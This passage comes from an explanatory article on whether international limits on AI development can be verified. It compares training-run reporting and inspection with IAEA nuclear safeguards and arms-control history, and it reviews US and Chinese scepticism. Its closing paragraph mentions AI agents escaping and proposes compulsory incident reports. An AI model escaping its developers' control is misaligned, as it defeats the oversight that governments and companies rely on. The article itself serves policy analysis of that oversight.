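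The third method is to require developers to report their large training runs, as the EU already does. Reports can include the purpose of a run, which satellites can't detect. But this method relies on developers being honest, and it misses models that stay below the reporting threshold through distillation or better algorithms. Combining the three methods would help, because a developer that left a run out of its reports would still have to explain the electricity and chips it used.

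A rule like Anthropic's 14-day wait would be much harder to verify. The same model on the same chips might be answering customers or designing its successor, and the difference appears only in the company's internal records. An American evaluator working inside Anthropic might notice, but China and the United States seem unlikely to give each other's inspectors that kind of access.

### The comparison with nuclear inspection

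Supporters of verification often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons. The comparison is fair in some respects, because advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce, expensive and made by very few suppliers, and the facilities that use them in bulk are large. The Cold War also shows that enemies can accept inspection. Under a treaty signed in 1987, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah.

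However, AI differs from nuclear material in serious ways. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and that amount hardly changes. The computation needed for a given AI ability falls by about two-thirds each year, so inspectors would have to look for ever smaller operations. A thief with a fast connection could also copy a model's weights in minutes, whereas plutonium cannot be copied. Inspectors can find traces of enriched uranium on a wall long after the work has stopped, but a chip that trained a forbidden model looks like any other chip.

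The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full IAEA inspections mainly of countries that have no nuclear weapons, while five recognised nuclear powers keep theirs. An AI agreement would instead have to start with the United States and China, which have the most to hide. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are therefore a better model than the IAEA, but a discouraging one, because the last of them, New START, expired in February 2026.

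Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while IAEA inspectors visited the sites it had declared. Governments then wrote a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in the countries that accept it. An AI inspectorate limited to declared data centres could miss secret work elsewhere, as the IAEA did in Iraq.

### The sceptics and their critics

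The American government has refused to slow down. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also said the technology had some bad elements and people had to be careful. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

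He may be right about China. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* describes a December forum in Hong Kong where leading Chinese experts rejected calls by OpenAI and Anthropic to slow AI development. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said that development matters more than anything else. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can achieve together. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. In the table's terms, neither government seems to think the benefits of restraint outweigh what it would lose.

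History also supports the sceptics. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, in 1972 and then built an enormous secret programme to make such weapons. A country that slowed its AI development because of a rival's unverified promise could be deceived in the same way, and might not find out until the rival had a decisive lead.

That is a strong argument against trusting promises, but a weaker one against developing ways to verify them. Developing verification methods takes years and doesn't commit anyone to using them. If governments wait for a disaster before they start, they will have to choose between an agreement they cannot verify and no agreement. The July letter's signatories asked for this research, and a government that intends to race could fund it without slowing any company.

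Another reply is that the United States could safely slow its own companies if it first lengthened its lead. Amodei supports tighter limits on chip exports partly for this reason. But such limits make inspections harder to agree on, because a Chinese government held back by American export controls has little reason to let inspectors into its data centres. The United States could instead offer China better access to chips in return for accepting inspection, though few people in Washington would support that at present.

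The United States and China seem much closer to agreeing on incident reporting than on slowing AI development. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, opposed a slowdown but thought AI could have safety standards and compulsory incident reports, as civil aviation does. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said that recursive self-improvement had already begun. Both governments could require their companies to report escaped AI agents without delaying any model, and could share those reports through the channel that Trump and Xi agreed on.
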